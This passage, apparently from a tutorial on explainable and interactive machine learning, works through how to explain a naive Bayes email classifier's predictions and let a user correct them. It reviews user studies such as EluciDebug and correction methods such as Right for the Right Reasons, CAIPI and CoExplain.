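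The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated all twelve prices themselves before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment, and that estimating first made them look at it properly. Another possibility was that people who had just guessed the model's price stuck too close to their guess. In the fourth experiment, participants didn't guess the model's price, and transparency was still harmful. But the harm was no longer statistically significant when a red notice pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This supports the information overload explanation, though nobody measured where people were looking.

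In the first two experiments, participants who could see the workings of the eight-feature model made the largest errors, both in guessing the model's predictions and in estimating ordinary prices. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and noticed the result only afterwards.

Not all of this applies to Alice, because the participants couldn't correct the model, and the visible workings described the whole model, which is closer to her third layer than to her first. Transparency helped the researchers, who built the traps after seeing from the model's numbers that it overvalued bathrooms. Somebody searching for faults may benefit from details that get in the way of somebody who just wants a price.

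Alice might stop looking at the message itself. She knows who Stanley is, but that helps only if she notices that he wrote it. The program could ask her where a message belongs before it shows its prediction, and her answer would also supply the foil. But if it asked about every message, she would be filing her email by hand. If it asked only when it was unsure, it might not ask about Stanley's message, which it put in hockey with 76% confidence. It seems more practical to keep the message prominent and hide the numbers until she wants them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also recommend hiding a model's workings until the user asks, but they didn't test this.

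Users often won't ask for an explanation. In *Are explanations always important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks about everyday software that made intelligent guesses for them. The participants wanted an explanation in only 7% of the entries. However, as Kulesza and colleagues point out, they had no direct control over the software's reasoning, so they couldn't act on an explanation. Alice can, but she has no reason to read one for the many messages that arrive in the right folder, so a short label is enough for those.

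### Evidence for layers

The most direct test of gradual disclosure is *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (Intelligent User Interfaces conference, 2026). In the study, 32 participants received an explanation of the data that a real estate recommendation program had learned from. They saw either a summary or a detailed version, either all at once or step by step. They then rated their mental workload and wrote a critique of the program.

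People who received the detailed explanation in steps wrote the best critiques, and their workload was about the same as with a summary. Showing all the detail at once didn't reliably produce better critiques than a summary, and dividing a summary into steps helped little. These results are encouraging for layered explanations, but the study had only 32 people, about eight in each of four groups, and critiquing training data differs from correcting a classifier.

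Layered explanations also require deciding what to leave out of the top layers. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, built layered explanations for a system that draws logical conclusions, for example that a ship is fishing illegally. They started with the complete chain of reasoning and applied up to three rules, each removing one type of information. The 123 online participants and five industry experts generally preferred the more complex versions, as long as the low-level logical steps were removed. They gave lower ratings to explanations that included common knowledge or background they didn't need. The experts didn't need some background that other people may have wanted.

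The results are about preferences, so they can't show which version people understood best. They do suggest that a designer should choose what to show by the type of information and not just by length. In Alice's program, the step that makes the three probabilities add up to 1 can stay hidden because it never changes which folder the program picks. The pseudo-count has to be easy to get to, even though it looks just as technical, because she can use it to correct the classifier.

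Opening a layer should also take little effort. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, gave 64 people counterfactual explanations from one of three interfaces. One kept the settings fixed, one varied them at random, and one let users decide which features to exclude or give more weight. All three provided equivalent information. The people who chose their own settings understood the classifier no better than the rest, and they reported the most mental demand and frustration. Those settings were more complicated than a button marked "show all words", but the result suggests that Alice shouldn't have to configure her own explanations.

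### Reading more than the explanation says

People also fill gaps in an explanation with guesses. Every participant in the music study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. The list of features was complete but not labeled as complete, and one participant who had read it several times still asked whether the program considered the lyrics.

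For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people and showed them three explanations of an AI's decision on a credit card limit. One ranked the features by their contribution, one was a counterfactual, and one was a curve showing how the score would change if a single feature changed. People generally understood what an explanation stated, but when they needed something it didn't contain, they often made up an answer without noticing, for example by treating the curves as a measure of how important each feature was.

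Giving people more explanations, either on a dashboard or through a chatbot, didn't reliably correct these mistakes. This is a problem for layered explanations, because someone who has already drawn a false conclusion from the top layer may see no reason to open the next one, or may read it in the light of that conclusion. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that detects when the current explanation can't answer a user's question. It tells the user this, explains why, and offers a different explanation that can. In an online study with 316 people, this significantly improved participants' ability to recognise conclusions that the explanation didn't support.

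Alice could misread her contrast in at least three ways:

- She might think that the program ignores "team", because the explanation doesn't mention it. Against project, "team" favours hockey by a factor of 4.
- She might take "stanley" for the program's strongest hockey word. That is "goalie", which is 29 times as probable in hockey as in baseball but doesn't occur in this message.
- She might expect the message to go to baseball without "stanley", when it would go to project.

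A warning about every possible misreading would be longer than the explanation. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, make this objection to lists of limitations and propose pairing each explanation with a second one that covers its most misleading gap. If X is the main explanation and Y the candidate for the second, the new information in Y is

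H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount Y shares with X. The overlap should be small, so that Y doesn't repeat what the user already knows, but not zero, because the user has to see how X and Y fit together. H depends on such things as length and the number of new concepts, and there is no exact way to calculate it, so the formula can guide a choice but a program can't run it. The proposal did not include a user study.

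For Stanley's message, a good second explanation would be "Without 'stanley', this message would go to project (42%), just ahead of baseball (39%)". It shares a word with the contrast and corrects the most harmful of the three misreadings. A short note, such as "This compares only hockey and baseball", would help the user see that the contrast leaves out project. Both fit on the top layer.

### Making the classifier smaller

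The designer can keep explanations both short and complete by using fewer features in the classifier. Kulesza and colleagues point out that a program with 10,000 features could show only the ten that matter most to each prediction, but its explanation would then be incomplete. A classifier with only ten features could show them all in a list of the same length.

The EluciDebug team wanted users to be able to see every word the classifier used, so they set an upper limit of 50 words. They settled on 10 because the F1 score did not improve between 10 and 50 words in trial runs. The program chose the words by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word occurs in a message helps in guessing the message's folder. The limit reduces accuracy once users have labeled a lot of messages, as discussed in the section on testing the loop.

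In half an hour, the participants removed an average of 7.4 of the ten initial words and added 34.5 others. After deleting a few of the words they had added, they finished with about 36. The classifier had started with only ten labeled messages, so some of its first words were probably there by chance. The results suggest that people will put up with a longer list if they have chosen most of it themselves, though the study didn't test this.

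The apartment experiments also support using small models, since people were best at predicting the output of the two-feature model, which was almost as accurate as the eight-feature one. But whether a small model can be accurate depends on the task. A few words can be enough to tell text about hockey from text about baseball, but telling a beagle from a foxhound in a photo takes many more than ten pixels.

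### Setting the amount of detail

A designer can combine these findings in the following order. Most steps have some supporting evidence, but the procedure as a whole is untested.

1. Remove features from the classifier until its accuracy on new items begins to fall, and keep the smallest set that avoids the drop.
2. Write the complete explanation with the five kinds of information as a checklist, and test it for soundness.
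3. Put the contrast on the top layer, with the strongest features first.
4. Add one line about its scope and one "what if" result that corrects the likeliest misreading.
5. Put the full list of features one click below, and the calculation one click below that.
6. Let a few users try it. Ask them what the classifier uses and where it would put some new items, including one that belongs to neither the fact nor the foil.

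The third step needs a rule for where to stop. For Stanley's message, "stanley" alone gives odds of 10 to 1 for hockey against baseball, but the real odds are 5 to 1, so the explanation must also show "schedule". It can leave out "team", which has a ratio of 1. In a longer message, dropping every word with a ratio close to 1 can hide a large combined effect. Thirty words that each favour hockey by a factor of only 1.1 together favour it by a factor of 17, more than "stanley" does. The program should combine such words into a single line that the user can open, such as "30 other words, together 17 times as probable in hockey".

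The trial in the last step should show which way to adjust:

| What users do | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reread one part and ignore the rest | Too much detail in that part | Move some of it down a layer |
| Miss something odd in the item itself | Too much on the screen at once | Show the item first and hide the numbers |
| Name features that the classifier doesn't have | Too little about the inputs | Say that nothing outside the list counts |
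| Predict the fact and the foil well but not a third class | Too little beyond the contrast | Add a "what if" result for the third class |
| Doubt that one feature can be the whole reason | Too little detail, or an unsound explanation | Check soundness first, then add features |

If Alice asks what a number means, the layer probably contains too much detail, and if she asks whether the program also looks at the date, it contains too little. Asking people which version they prefer is a poor substitute for watching them. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, participants preferred the summaries because they were comfortable to read, but the summaries didn't lead to better critiques.

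## Letting the user correct the classifier through the explanation

Alice has read that the classifier filed her message under hockey because of the word "stanley", and she knows why that is wrong. If the classifier uses naive Bayes, she can correct it by changing the one number that represents the word. Most other classifiers have no such number, so their designers have to turn her correction into something the classifier can learn from. With either kind, her correction may be mistaken, or it may fix this message but cause the classifier to misfile others.

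### The four correction principles in EluciDebug

The principle "be actionable" rests on the finding that people ignore explanations when they can't see the benefit of reading them. EluciDebug therefore shows each word's importance as a bar that users can drag up or down, so they learn how the program works while they sort their messages.

The principle "Be reversible" lets users undo corrections that make the predictions worse, and EluciDebug lets them undo as many steps as they like. Kulesza and colleagues add that being able to undo changes easily may encourage people to experiment, which also helps them learn. How easy a correction is to undo depends on the classifier. In naive Bayes, each correction adds an amount to one count, and the program can subtract it at any time. In a neural network, a correction changes all the weights, so the program has to keep an earlier copy or retrain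 the network without the correction.

The reason for "always honour feedback" is that, in Yang and Newman's study of thermostats that learn their owners' habits, people stopped giving feedback when it seemed to have no effect. EluciDebug therefore preserves the weight of each correction as the user files more messages.

"Show incremental changes" matters because a useful correction often doesn't move any messages. If Alice raises the baseball pseudo-count of "stanley" from 1 to 11, hockey's lead over baseball shrinks from 5:1 to about 1.1:1, but the message stays in hockey. She might conclude that her correction had no effect. EluciDebug uses arrows to show what has changed, so she would see that one more change in the same direction would move the message to baseball.

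### One correction, worked through

Suppose Alice raises the pseudo-count from 1 to 21. The smoothed count of "stanley" goes from 2 to 22, and the baseball row now adds up to 120 instead of 100. Baseball's product for Stanley's message becomes

(22/120) × (40/120) × (20/120) ≈ 0.0102

Hockey's is still 0.0080, so baseball wins by about 1.27 to 1. Its probability is 53%, against 42% for hockey and 5% for project.

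The correction also changes the effect of words that Alice didn't touch. The shares of all the words in a folder add up to 100%, so when "stanley" gets a larger share, every other word gets a smaller one. "Team" still has a count of 40 in the baseball row, but that is now 40 out of 120. In the hockey row it is 40 out of 100, so "team", which was neutral, now favours hockey by 1.2 to 1.

For the same reason, dragging the bar further doesn't always help. Any pseudo-count from 14 to 145 moves the message to baseball, and 48 gives baseball its biggest lead, about 1.5 to 1. At 146 the message goes back to hockey, because "team" and "schedule" have lost so much of their share in baseball. The user wouldn't expect that, so the program should recalculate the prediction while she drags.

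A designer could avoid the side effect by raising the probability of "stanley" in baseball without changing the probabilities of the other words. But the probabilities in that row would then add up to more than 100%. They would no longer be probabilities in the ordinary sense, and describing them as probabilities in an explanation would make it unsound.

### Keeping the correction from fading

Alice's pseudo-count has less effect as she files more mail and the real counts grow. Suppose that all the real counts grow tenfold and her pseudo-count stays at 21. "Stanley" has now occurred 190 times in hockey and 10 times in baseball, and an extra 20 occurrences make little difference among 950 words. The classifier predicts hockey again, by about 3.1 to 1, so her correction has stopped working even though she hasn't withdrawn it.

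To prevent this, the program can treat her change as a share of the folder instead of a fixed number of words. She added 20 occurrences when the baseball folder contained 95 real ones, so the pseudo-count becomes

p = 1 + 20 × (real words in the folder now / 95)

With 950 real words, p is 201 and baseball wins by about 1.31 to 1. The table gives the ratios of hockey to baseball at each stage:

| | Before the correction | After it | Ten times the mail, p = 21 | Ten times the mail, p = 201 |
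|---|---|---|---|---|
| team | 1 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| stanley | 10 | 1.09 | 6.29 | 1.09 |
| schedule | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| product | 5 | 0.79 | 3.12 | 0.76 |

Rescaling also has a drawback. If somebody else takes over the team and Stanley stops writing, the correction keeps its full strength even though the reason for it has gone. Letting the correction fade would solve this but break the promise to honour feedback. It seems better to mark the part of the bar that comes from Alice, so that she can see an old correction and remove it herself.

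### Penalising the wrong reason

A neural network has no pseudo-counts, but a designer can change what it is trained to do. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark features that shouldn't matter and then penalise the network for relying on them. During training, the network's weights are adjusted to make the following sum, called the loss, as small as possible:

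loss = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ ln ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ ln ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n runs over the items, k over the classes and d over the features.

- The part before λ₁ rewards right answers. The label y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability that the network gives to each class.
- The part with λ₁ penalises wrong reasons. A is 1 where somebody has marked a feature as irrelevant to an item and 0 everywhere else. The derivative measures how strongly the probabilities respond to that feature.
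- The part with λ₂ is a standard one that keeps all the weights θ small.

Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients for relevant features instead, but a relevant feature can rightly have a small gradient when the network is sure of its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also chose not to delete the marked features, because people's marks may be imprecise. With a penalty, the network can still use a marked feature if the data support it strongly enough.

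Researchers tested this kind of correction on images of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch gave away the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Once the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as that of a network trained without patches.

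If the strength of the penalty, λ₁, is far too high, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing. Such a setting is usually chosen by testing which value works best on held-out data, but that fails if the held-out data contain the same misleading pattern. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the part of the loss that rewards right answers.

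Alice would also need to mark enough items. In a test with small coloured images, a network used the corner pixels although another rule worked equally well. It took about 1,000 marked images to make the network switch to the other rule, or 50 if every training batch included some of them. Marking is even harder when the features mean nothing on their own, as with single pixels.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) objects that penalising wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach a model the right ones, so it may be little better than using ordinary labels. For example, if the classifier stopped using "stanley" altogether, Alice's message would go to project, not baseball. The coloured images also give the objection some support, because marking only the corners reduced accuracy until the network had enough training data. But when Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners,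 which in effect identified the right reason, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without any marks.

Contrast could make the penalty more precise. The formula adds up all the classes, so a mark against "stanley" discourages the network from using the word for any choice of folder. Alice only objects to its role in choosing hockey over baseball. With the scores z from the section on separating two classes, the penalty for that choice alone would be

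λ₁ × (∂(z_hockey − z_baseball) / ∂x_stanley)²

In her naive Bayes classifier, the derivative is 2.30 for "stanley" and 0 for "team". Ross and colleagues describe penalties for particular classes as a natural extension but didn't try them.

Sometimes the user can see that a reason is wrong but doesn't know what to mark. The method for this case is to train a network, mark the features it relied on most, and train another that has to avoid them. Repeating this gives several networks with different reasons, and the user can choose among them. On the digits with patches, one repetition restored normal accuracy without anyone telling the program about the patches.

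### Adding altered copies of the item

The penalty needs access to the network's gradients. CAIPI, a method from Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, only needs to be able to retrain the classifier, because it turns the correction into extra training items. It works in rounds:

1. Train the classifier on the labeled items.
2. Choose an unlabeled item whose label would be informative, such as one about which the classifier is unsure.
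3. Predict its class and explain the prediction. CAIPI uses LIME, which fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around that item.
4. Ask the user for the correct label if the prediction is wrong. If it is right but the explanation is wrong, ask which of the listed features shouldn't count.
5. For each of those features, make a few copies of the item in which only that feature has a different value. The copies keep the item's label.
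6. Add the item and its copies to the training data and start again.

The classifier learns from the copies that the label stays the same when the feature changes. Teso and Kersting tested this on pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading patch. A network trained without corrections classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised accuracy to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above the 85% achieved with the penalty from Ross and colleagues.

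A program made those corrections by altering the patch in every training image, which no user would do tens of thousands of times. Teso and Kersting also assumed that every correction was right and complete. They suggest giving the copies less weight if users are likely to make mistakes.

When a prediction is wrong, CAIPI asks only for a new label, so its procedure doesn't cover Alice's case. One could extend it by labeling the copies "baseball". Suppose the program adds Stanley's message to the baseball folder with four copies, each of which replaces "stanley" with a different word from the vocabulary. If we ignore the change in folder size, hockey would still beat baseball by 3.4 to 1, the same as if Alice had only relabeled the message. The copies don't help because none of them adds another "stanley" to the baseball folder.

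Teso and Kersting found a similar limit with support vector machines, which classify items by drawing a boundary between the classes. A version that spread its weight over many features hardly responded to the copies, while one that concentrated its weight on a few learned the intended rule. A designer therefore has to choose the correction method and the classifier together.

### Editing concepts and rules

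Users can correct a classifier more directly if it bases its predictions on concepts they understand. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with two stages. The first estimates named concepts, such as whether a bird in a photo has a striped wing, and the second predicts the class from those concepts alone. If the first stage wrongly detects a stripe, the user can switch that concept off and the second stage recalculates the class.

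That correction repairs only one prediction. The first stage will make the same mistake in the next photo unless the program also uses the correction as a training label. If the first stage gets the concept right but the second stage gives it too much weight, the user has to change that weight, which may change every prediction that uses the concept. A concept may also respond to something other than what its name suggests, and then the user would be relying on a label that misdescribes what the model detects.

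Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, let users rewrite the rules. Their program, CoExplain, first trains a decision tree as a surrogate for a neural network. The user changes the tree, and CoExplain builds a new network that makes exactly the same decisions as the edited tree:

1. Each yes-or-no question becomes two artificial neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no".
2. The next layer combines the answers along each path. For two answers p and q, each 1 if it fits the path and 0 if not, it calculates max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only if both fit.
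3. The last layer adds up the paths that lead to the same class and caps the sum at 1, so one matching path is enough.

CoExplain replaces the sharp cut-off in each question with a smooth curve so that it can train the network further. If the user asks for help, it looks for a better version by minimising

loss = L_data + λ_b × L_behaviour + λ_t × L_topology

L_data measures errors on the training data. L_behaviour measures how far the new tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree, and L_topology estimates how many edits would turn one tree into the other. The user sets λ_b and λ_t with two sliders and can lock a threshold, such as an age of 40, so that training can't change it. CoExplain then displays its revision beside the user's tree, and the user can accept all, part or none of it.

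This division of labour suits what people can do. In a preliminary study with 14 students, participants wanted rules that made sense to them but often had no idea where to set a threshold, such as the age or blood pressure at which a rule should apply. Similarly, Alice knows that "stanley" should count for baseball, but her knowledge of the team gives her no reason to choose 21 rather than 5.

Editing a rule may also take less work than labeling. In a study by Chen and colleagues, users spent an average of 3.4 minutes editing rules, which brought a network for predicting heart disease closer to a target set of rules. The researchers calculated that getting equally close by labeling would take 148 labels, or about 16 minutes at an assumed 6.6 seconds each. The labels were simulated, and the comparison covers a single task.

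### Naming what sets two items apart

In the methods above, the program explains a prediction by its features. It can also point to an earlier item, and the user can reply with the difference between the two. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, study this exchange, which Dasgupta and colleagues first defined in 2018. Each round runs as follows:

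1. A new item arrives.
2. The program predicts its class and shows an earlier item from that class as the reason.
3. If the prediction is right, the user does nothing.
4. If it is wrong, the user gives the correct class and names a feature that the new item has and the earlier one lacks.

In their example, a program calls an animal a zebra because it resembles an earlier zebra. The user answers that it is a horse, because it has no stripes. The absence of stripes counts as a feature here. Similarly, if Alice's program justified its prediction with an old message about the Stanley Cup, she could reply that the new message doesn't mention a goalie. She could not express this contrast between two messages with folders alone.

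One such answer can replace any number of labels. Suppose that a single word, from an infinite list of candidates, decides whether a message is about baseball. A program that learns only from labels can face a sequence of messages and get every one wrong. A program that also gets feature feedback can predict "not baseball" until its first mistake. Alice then names the word, and the program makes no more mistakes.

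Bar Oz and colleagues prove how many mistakes the best algorithm will make in general. They assign each learning problem a number, d, which depends on what the user might answer. If the user's answers are always consistent, the best algorithm makes at most d mistakes. If up to k answers are faulty, their algorithm still guarantees no more than

(k + 1) × d + k

With d = 5, three faulty answers (k = 3) raise the limit from 5 mistakes to 23. For some problems, no algorithm can guarantee fewer than (k + 1) × d − k − 2 mistakes, which is 15 here.

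Learning from labels alone is less fragile, because over a long run each wrong label adds only about one to the limit on mistakes. The proof shows that feature feedback can do more damage because, after a wrong label, the program may keep citing that item as its reason, and the user's answers then describe differences from a mislabeled item. Some more ordinary problems tolerate faulty answers better than these constructed worst cases, but the worst cases are a good reason to let users inspect and remove the old items that a program cites.

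### Large pretrained models

Methods for correcting large language models are less developed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) describes how to train a smaller model on written reasoning labelled as right or wrong. The model learns to predict the answer from right reasoning and to revise wrong reasoning. This is meant to stop it from relying on superficial cues to get from a question to an answer. Because the corrections are part of the training data, the method is for developers, and Alice could not use it on her own email.

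If a language model sorted Alice's mail, the simplest correction would be an instruction such as "Stanley runs my baseball team". The instruction would not change the model and would work only while it was part of the input. It would have no fixed weight for her to inspect, so the program would have to rerun the model on old messages to measure the instruction's effect.

The alternative is to keep the part that the user edits small. Chen and colleagues propose, with only an exploratory example, that a language model suggest changes to a set of rules, which CoExplain then turns into a network. The language model would help the user word the rules, and the rules would determine the predictions. They also show how their method could handle raw signals, by measuring features of a heart trace, such as the length of each beat's main spike, and applying a tree to those measurements. The trees in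 their study had at most 16 leaves and the networks about 150 neurons, so the study doesn't show that people can edit a large model this way.

### When the correction is wrong

Most corrections may well be sensible. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, found the quality of people's corrections generally satisfactory in two studies with 713 participants. But Alice's change to "stanley" shows that even a well-founded correction can do harm. Here is its effect on four invented messages:

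| Words in the message | Where it belongs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| team, stanley, schedule | baseball | hockey, 76% | baseball, 53% |
| stanley, schedule | hockey (it lists Stanley Cup games) | hockey, 61% | baseball, 52% |
| team, stanley | baseball | hockey, 90% | hockey, 56% |
| team (three times), schedule | baseball | baseball, 64% | hockey, 48% |

Alice's correction fixes the message she is looking at but causes two others to be misclassified, one of which doesn't contain "stanley". The classification of another message from Stanley doesn't change. Four chosen messages can't show how often this would happen in a real inbox, but Alice would want to know about these side effects.

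Suppose Alice then finds the message about Stanley Cup games in baseball and raises the pseudo-count of "stanley" in hockey by 60. That message goes back to hockey, and Stanley's first message stays in baseball. Both are now filed correctly, but only because the larger count for "stanley" has reduced the share of "team" in hockey, so that "team" now favours baseball by 1.33 to 1, which is a reason Alice never gave. She would do better to add "cup" as a new feature, because "stanley" can't distinguish the man from the trophy.

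Kulesza and colleagues recognise that new feedback may contradict old, and that it's hard to balance labels against changes to features. If the latest correction overrides earlier feedback, Alice can see a clear result, and the arrows and the undo button let her recover from mistakes. This works well when she can check the changes at a glance. If a correction moves 40 messages, she may not look through them all, and a misfiled message can go unnoticed for weeks.

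The program could instead test each correction on messages with known labels and warn her if accuracy falls. That would catch many slips, but it assumes that the old labels are a good guide to what she wants now. The main study of CoExplain shows what can go wrong. Chen and colleagues trained the classifiers on one part of their data and gave the 43 participants background rules drawn from another part, so that the people and the classifier would disagree. They then measured accuracy on both parts:

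| Who could change the rules | Accuracy on the classifier's original data | Accuracy on the data behind the participants' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| The participant | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| The participant, with CoExplain's help | 69.9% | 75.7% |

A program that checked the participants' edits against its original data would have warned them that they were making it worse, even though the edits improved it on the data that their rules came from. The overall effect in the last column was not statistically significant, and part of the gain is unsurprising because the participants started from rules fitted to those data. But the digits with grey patches pose the same problem. A network that has learned to use the patch scores very well on data where the patch reveals the answer, so a warning could lead the user to abandon the right correction.

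A preview avoids this by leaving the judgement to the user. Before Alice commits her change, the program lists the messages that would move and where they would go. She would recognise the list of Stanley Cup games at once, whereas an accuracy figure would not have helped her spot it. EluciDebug provides part of such a preview by showing which messages contain the selected word. That isn't enough for a correction like Alice's, because the message with three mentions of "team" wouldn't be among them.

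Previews take time to read, and people may approve them without much thought. Participants accepted about 90% of the changes CoExplain suggested. That could mean the suggestions were good, but Chen and colleagues warn that users may defer too much to the AI, or trust their own expertise where it is limited.

For Alice's program, a reasonable compromise is to apply a correction at once if it moves only a few messages, and to show a preview first if it moves many or contradicts something she did earlier. The preview should start with the messages she filed herself. If she goes ahead, the program should apply the correction even if it calculates that accuracy will fall, and record the date and the messages moved. If a message about the hockey final is filed under baseball three weeks later, she can then find the correction that sent it there.

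## Testing whether the loop helps the user and the classifier

Alice's change to "stanley" fixed one message and misfiled two others, so a user who can edit a classifier's reasons won't necessarily improve it. She might have gained more by filing messages for half an hour instead. In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues compared these two approaches in an experiment with EluciDebug that covers more of the loop than any other study below.

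### Thirty minutes of hockey and baseball

The experiment had 77 participants, none of whom had taken more than an introductory programming course. Forty used EluciDebug with its explanations and a list of words whose importance they could change. The other 37 used a version without the explanations or the list, so they could only read and label messages.

The messages came from two internet discussion groups, one about hockey and one about baseball. The researchers chose two sports because words such as "player" and "team" occur in both. Each folder started with five labeled messages, and another 1,185 had no label. Everyone practised on messages about space and medicine, then had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

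Afterwards the participants took a written test of their mental models. They read three short messages about swimming and tennis, then predicted where a classifier trained only on those messages would file 12 new ones, and explained why. Each prediction depended on a single cue, which was an obvious word, a subtle word (one with no natural link to the sport that happened to occur in the training messages), or the sizes of the two folders. Since participants could guess the right folder, a researcher graded only their reasons, without knowing which group each participant belonged to. A correct reason earned two points and a partly correct one earned one.

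| Average result | Explanations and word editing | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-model score, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| – obvious words, out of 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| – subtle words, out of 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| – folder size, out of 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 if the classifier uses all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

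In half an hour, people with explanations made about 61 changes to words and labeled 47 messages, or one action every 17 seconds. Those without explanations labeled a message every 10 seconds, and one of them called the session "a long 30 minutes". Each action by the group with explanations improved the classifier about twice as much, and that group finished with better classifiers. They also found their program more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 on a six-point scale), and there was no sign that they found the work harder.

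The scores for folder size were very low in both groups, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.099).

### When plain labeling wins

The last row of the table shows the opposite result. EluciDebug's classifier used a short list of words, but most text classifiers use every word in their training data. Kulesza and colleagues therefore retrained each participant's classifier on the same labels with all the words, ignoring any edits. The group that had only labeled messages then scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87, after the same 30 minutes of work. Someone with many messages and an ordinary classifier would have done better to skip the explanations and just label messages.

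The same row gives reason to doubt that the edits helped. In the explanation group, a standard classifier using all the words reached an F1 score of 0.87 with 47 labels and no edits. With the same labels plus 61 edits, the classifier using the words people had chosen reached 0.85. The two classifiers use different words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edits, but the group's work on the word list didn't produce a higher score than a standard classifier got from their labels alone.

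Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.77 may also come from the length of the word list. For the group without explanations, the program reselected the ten best words after every label. The group with explanations finished with about 36 words. Using more than ten words had made no difference in earlier trial runs, but the jump from 0.77 to 0.94 shows that extra words help a great deal once there are nearly 200 labeled messages.

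Explanatory debugging still has a good case where messages are scarce. When Kulesza and colleagues compared classifiers after equal numbers of actions, the labels-only group was never ahead, with either set of words. That matches Alice's situation at the start of a hockey season, when she has a handful of messages and knows perfectly well which words matter. (The paper also gives the gain per action with all words, as 0.97% against 0.65%. Those figures are hard to use, because 182 labels at 0.65% each would add up to 118% on a scale that ends at 100%. An average of individual ratios can differ from the ratio of the averages, but that is a big gap.)

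The researchers suggest that where labeling is quick and practical, a combination of both kinds of feedback may work best, and the program may need to stress how useful labels can be. The word tools seem to have discouraged people from labeling. Three participants with these tools labeled no messages, while everyone in the other group labeled at least 56.

### What the experiment leaves open

The 52% rise in understanding reflects both what people had learned in half an hour and what they could look up during the test. For the written test, the explanation group received a chart of the important words, like the one in the program, and the other group did not. Subtle words account for 4.0 of the 5.4 points between the groups, and these are exactly the words that people could look up on the chart. The result does show that the explanation group could read the chart correctly and believed it.

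Kulesza and colleagues also report that, across all 77 participants, people with better mental models had better classifiers (a rank correlation of 0.28, p = 0.013). But the explanation group was higher on both measures, and this alone would produce a positive correlation, even if understanding made no difference to anyone's classifier. The correlation within each group would avoid this problem, but the paper doesn't give it.

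People got explanations and word editing together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Perhaps they only needed a box to type "goalie" in and a button marked "hockey". Or perhaps the explanations helped them choose which messages to label, and the editing added little.

There were only two folders, so nobody had to choose a foil. Participants edited the list of all words. They could not yet edit the explanation of an individual message, where Alice finds out about "stanley", and the researchers left open whether letting them do so would help.

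The study differs from Alice's case in two other ways that matter. Participants built up a classifier starting from ten messages, while Alice wants to repair one that mostly works. Each message's correct label was the discussion group where it had appeared, but only Alice can say what belongs in her folders.

### Knowing that something is wrong, but not what to change

The 2010 AutoCoder trial tested a narrower question, whether a person's corrections to the classifier's reasons help beyond the labels that person has supplied. Only one of the four versions led to better classifiers. Another version had the same two displays plus extra information about the program's logic, but its users achieved no significant improvement. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that so many displays confused people into making harmful corrections.

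Some participants also took the displays as instructions, so some of their corrections fed the program's own output back to it. One used the confidence chart to decide whenever unsure of a code, and another felt obliged to agree with the program. A third saw the bar that compared the codes and tried to even them out, although the task didn't call for equal numbers.

In the next study, in 2011, Kulesza and colleagues examined where people get stuck. They recruited 22 students without a background in computer science and had them work in pairs so that they would talk through what they were doing. Each pair had 40 minutes to sort 50 emails from the energy company Enron into five folders, which already held 20 messages each. The program could answer nine questions. Its answer to "Why won't this message be filed in Systems?" was a contrastive explanation with a foil chosen by the user, four years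 before EluciDebug. For each word, the program drew one bar for the predicted folder and one for the folder the user had named, and the user could drag either.

The pairs ran into 29 obstacles on average and filed only 16 messages. The researchers sorted the obstacles into types:

- 40% were about which word or message to change.
- 28% were about how a change had affected, or would affect, the other predictions.
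- 12% were about which way to drag a bar, or how far.
- 3% were surprises at what the program did in response.

So people could handle the bars well enough, but they had trouble because the display included all of the roughly 6,000 words the classifier used. In 19% of the cases where a pair got stuck choosing a word, their next step was to get stuck choosing another. Contrast doesn't help much if it covers the whole vocabulary. Showing only the words in the current message, starting with those that separate the two folders most, would have been easier for users. EluciDebug's limit of ten initial words was a response to this problem.

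The second type of obstacle arose when a pair concentrated on one folder. As that folder filled up, the classifier became more likely to put messages in it, so a few sensible changes could pull in dozens of unrelated messages. The participants' requests for information are good evidence for offering previews, since 42% of them were for concrete advice, such as which word to change, by how much, or with what effect.

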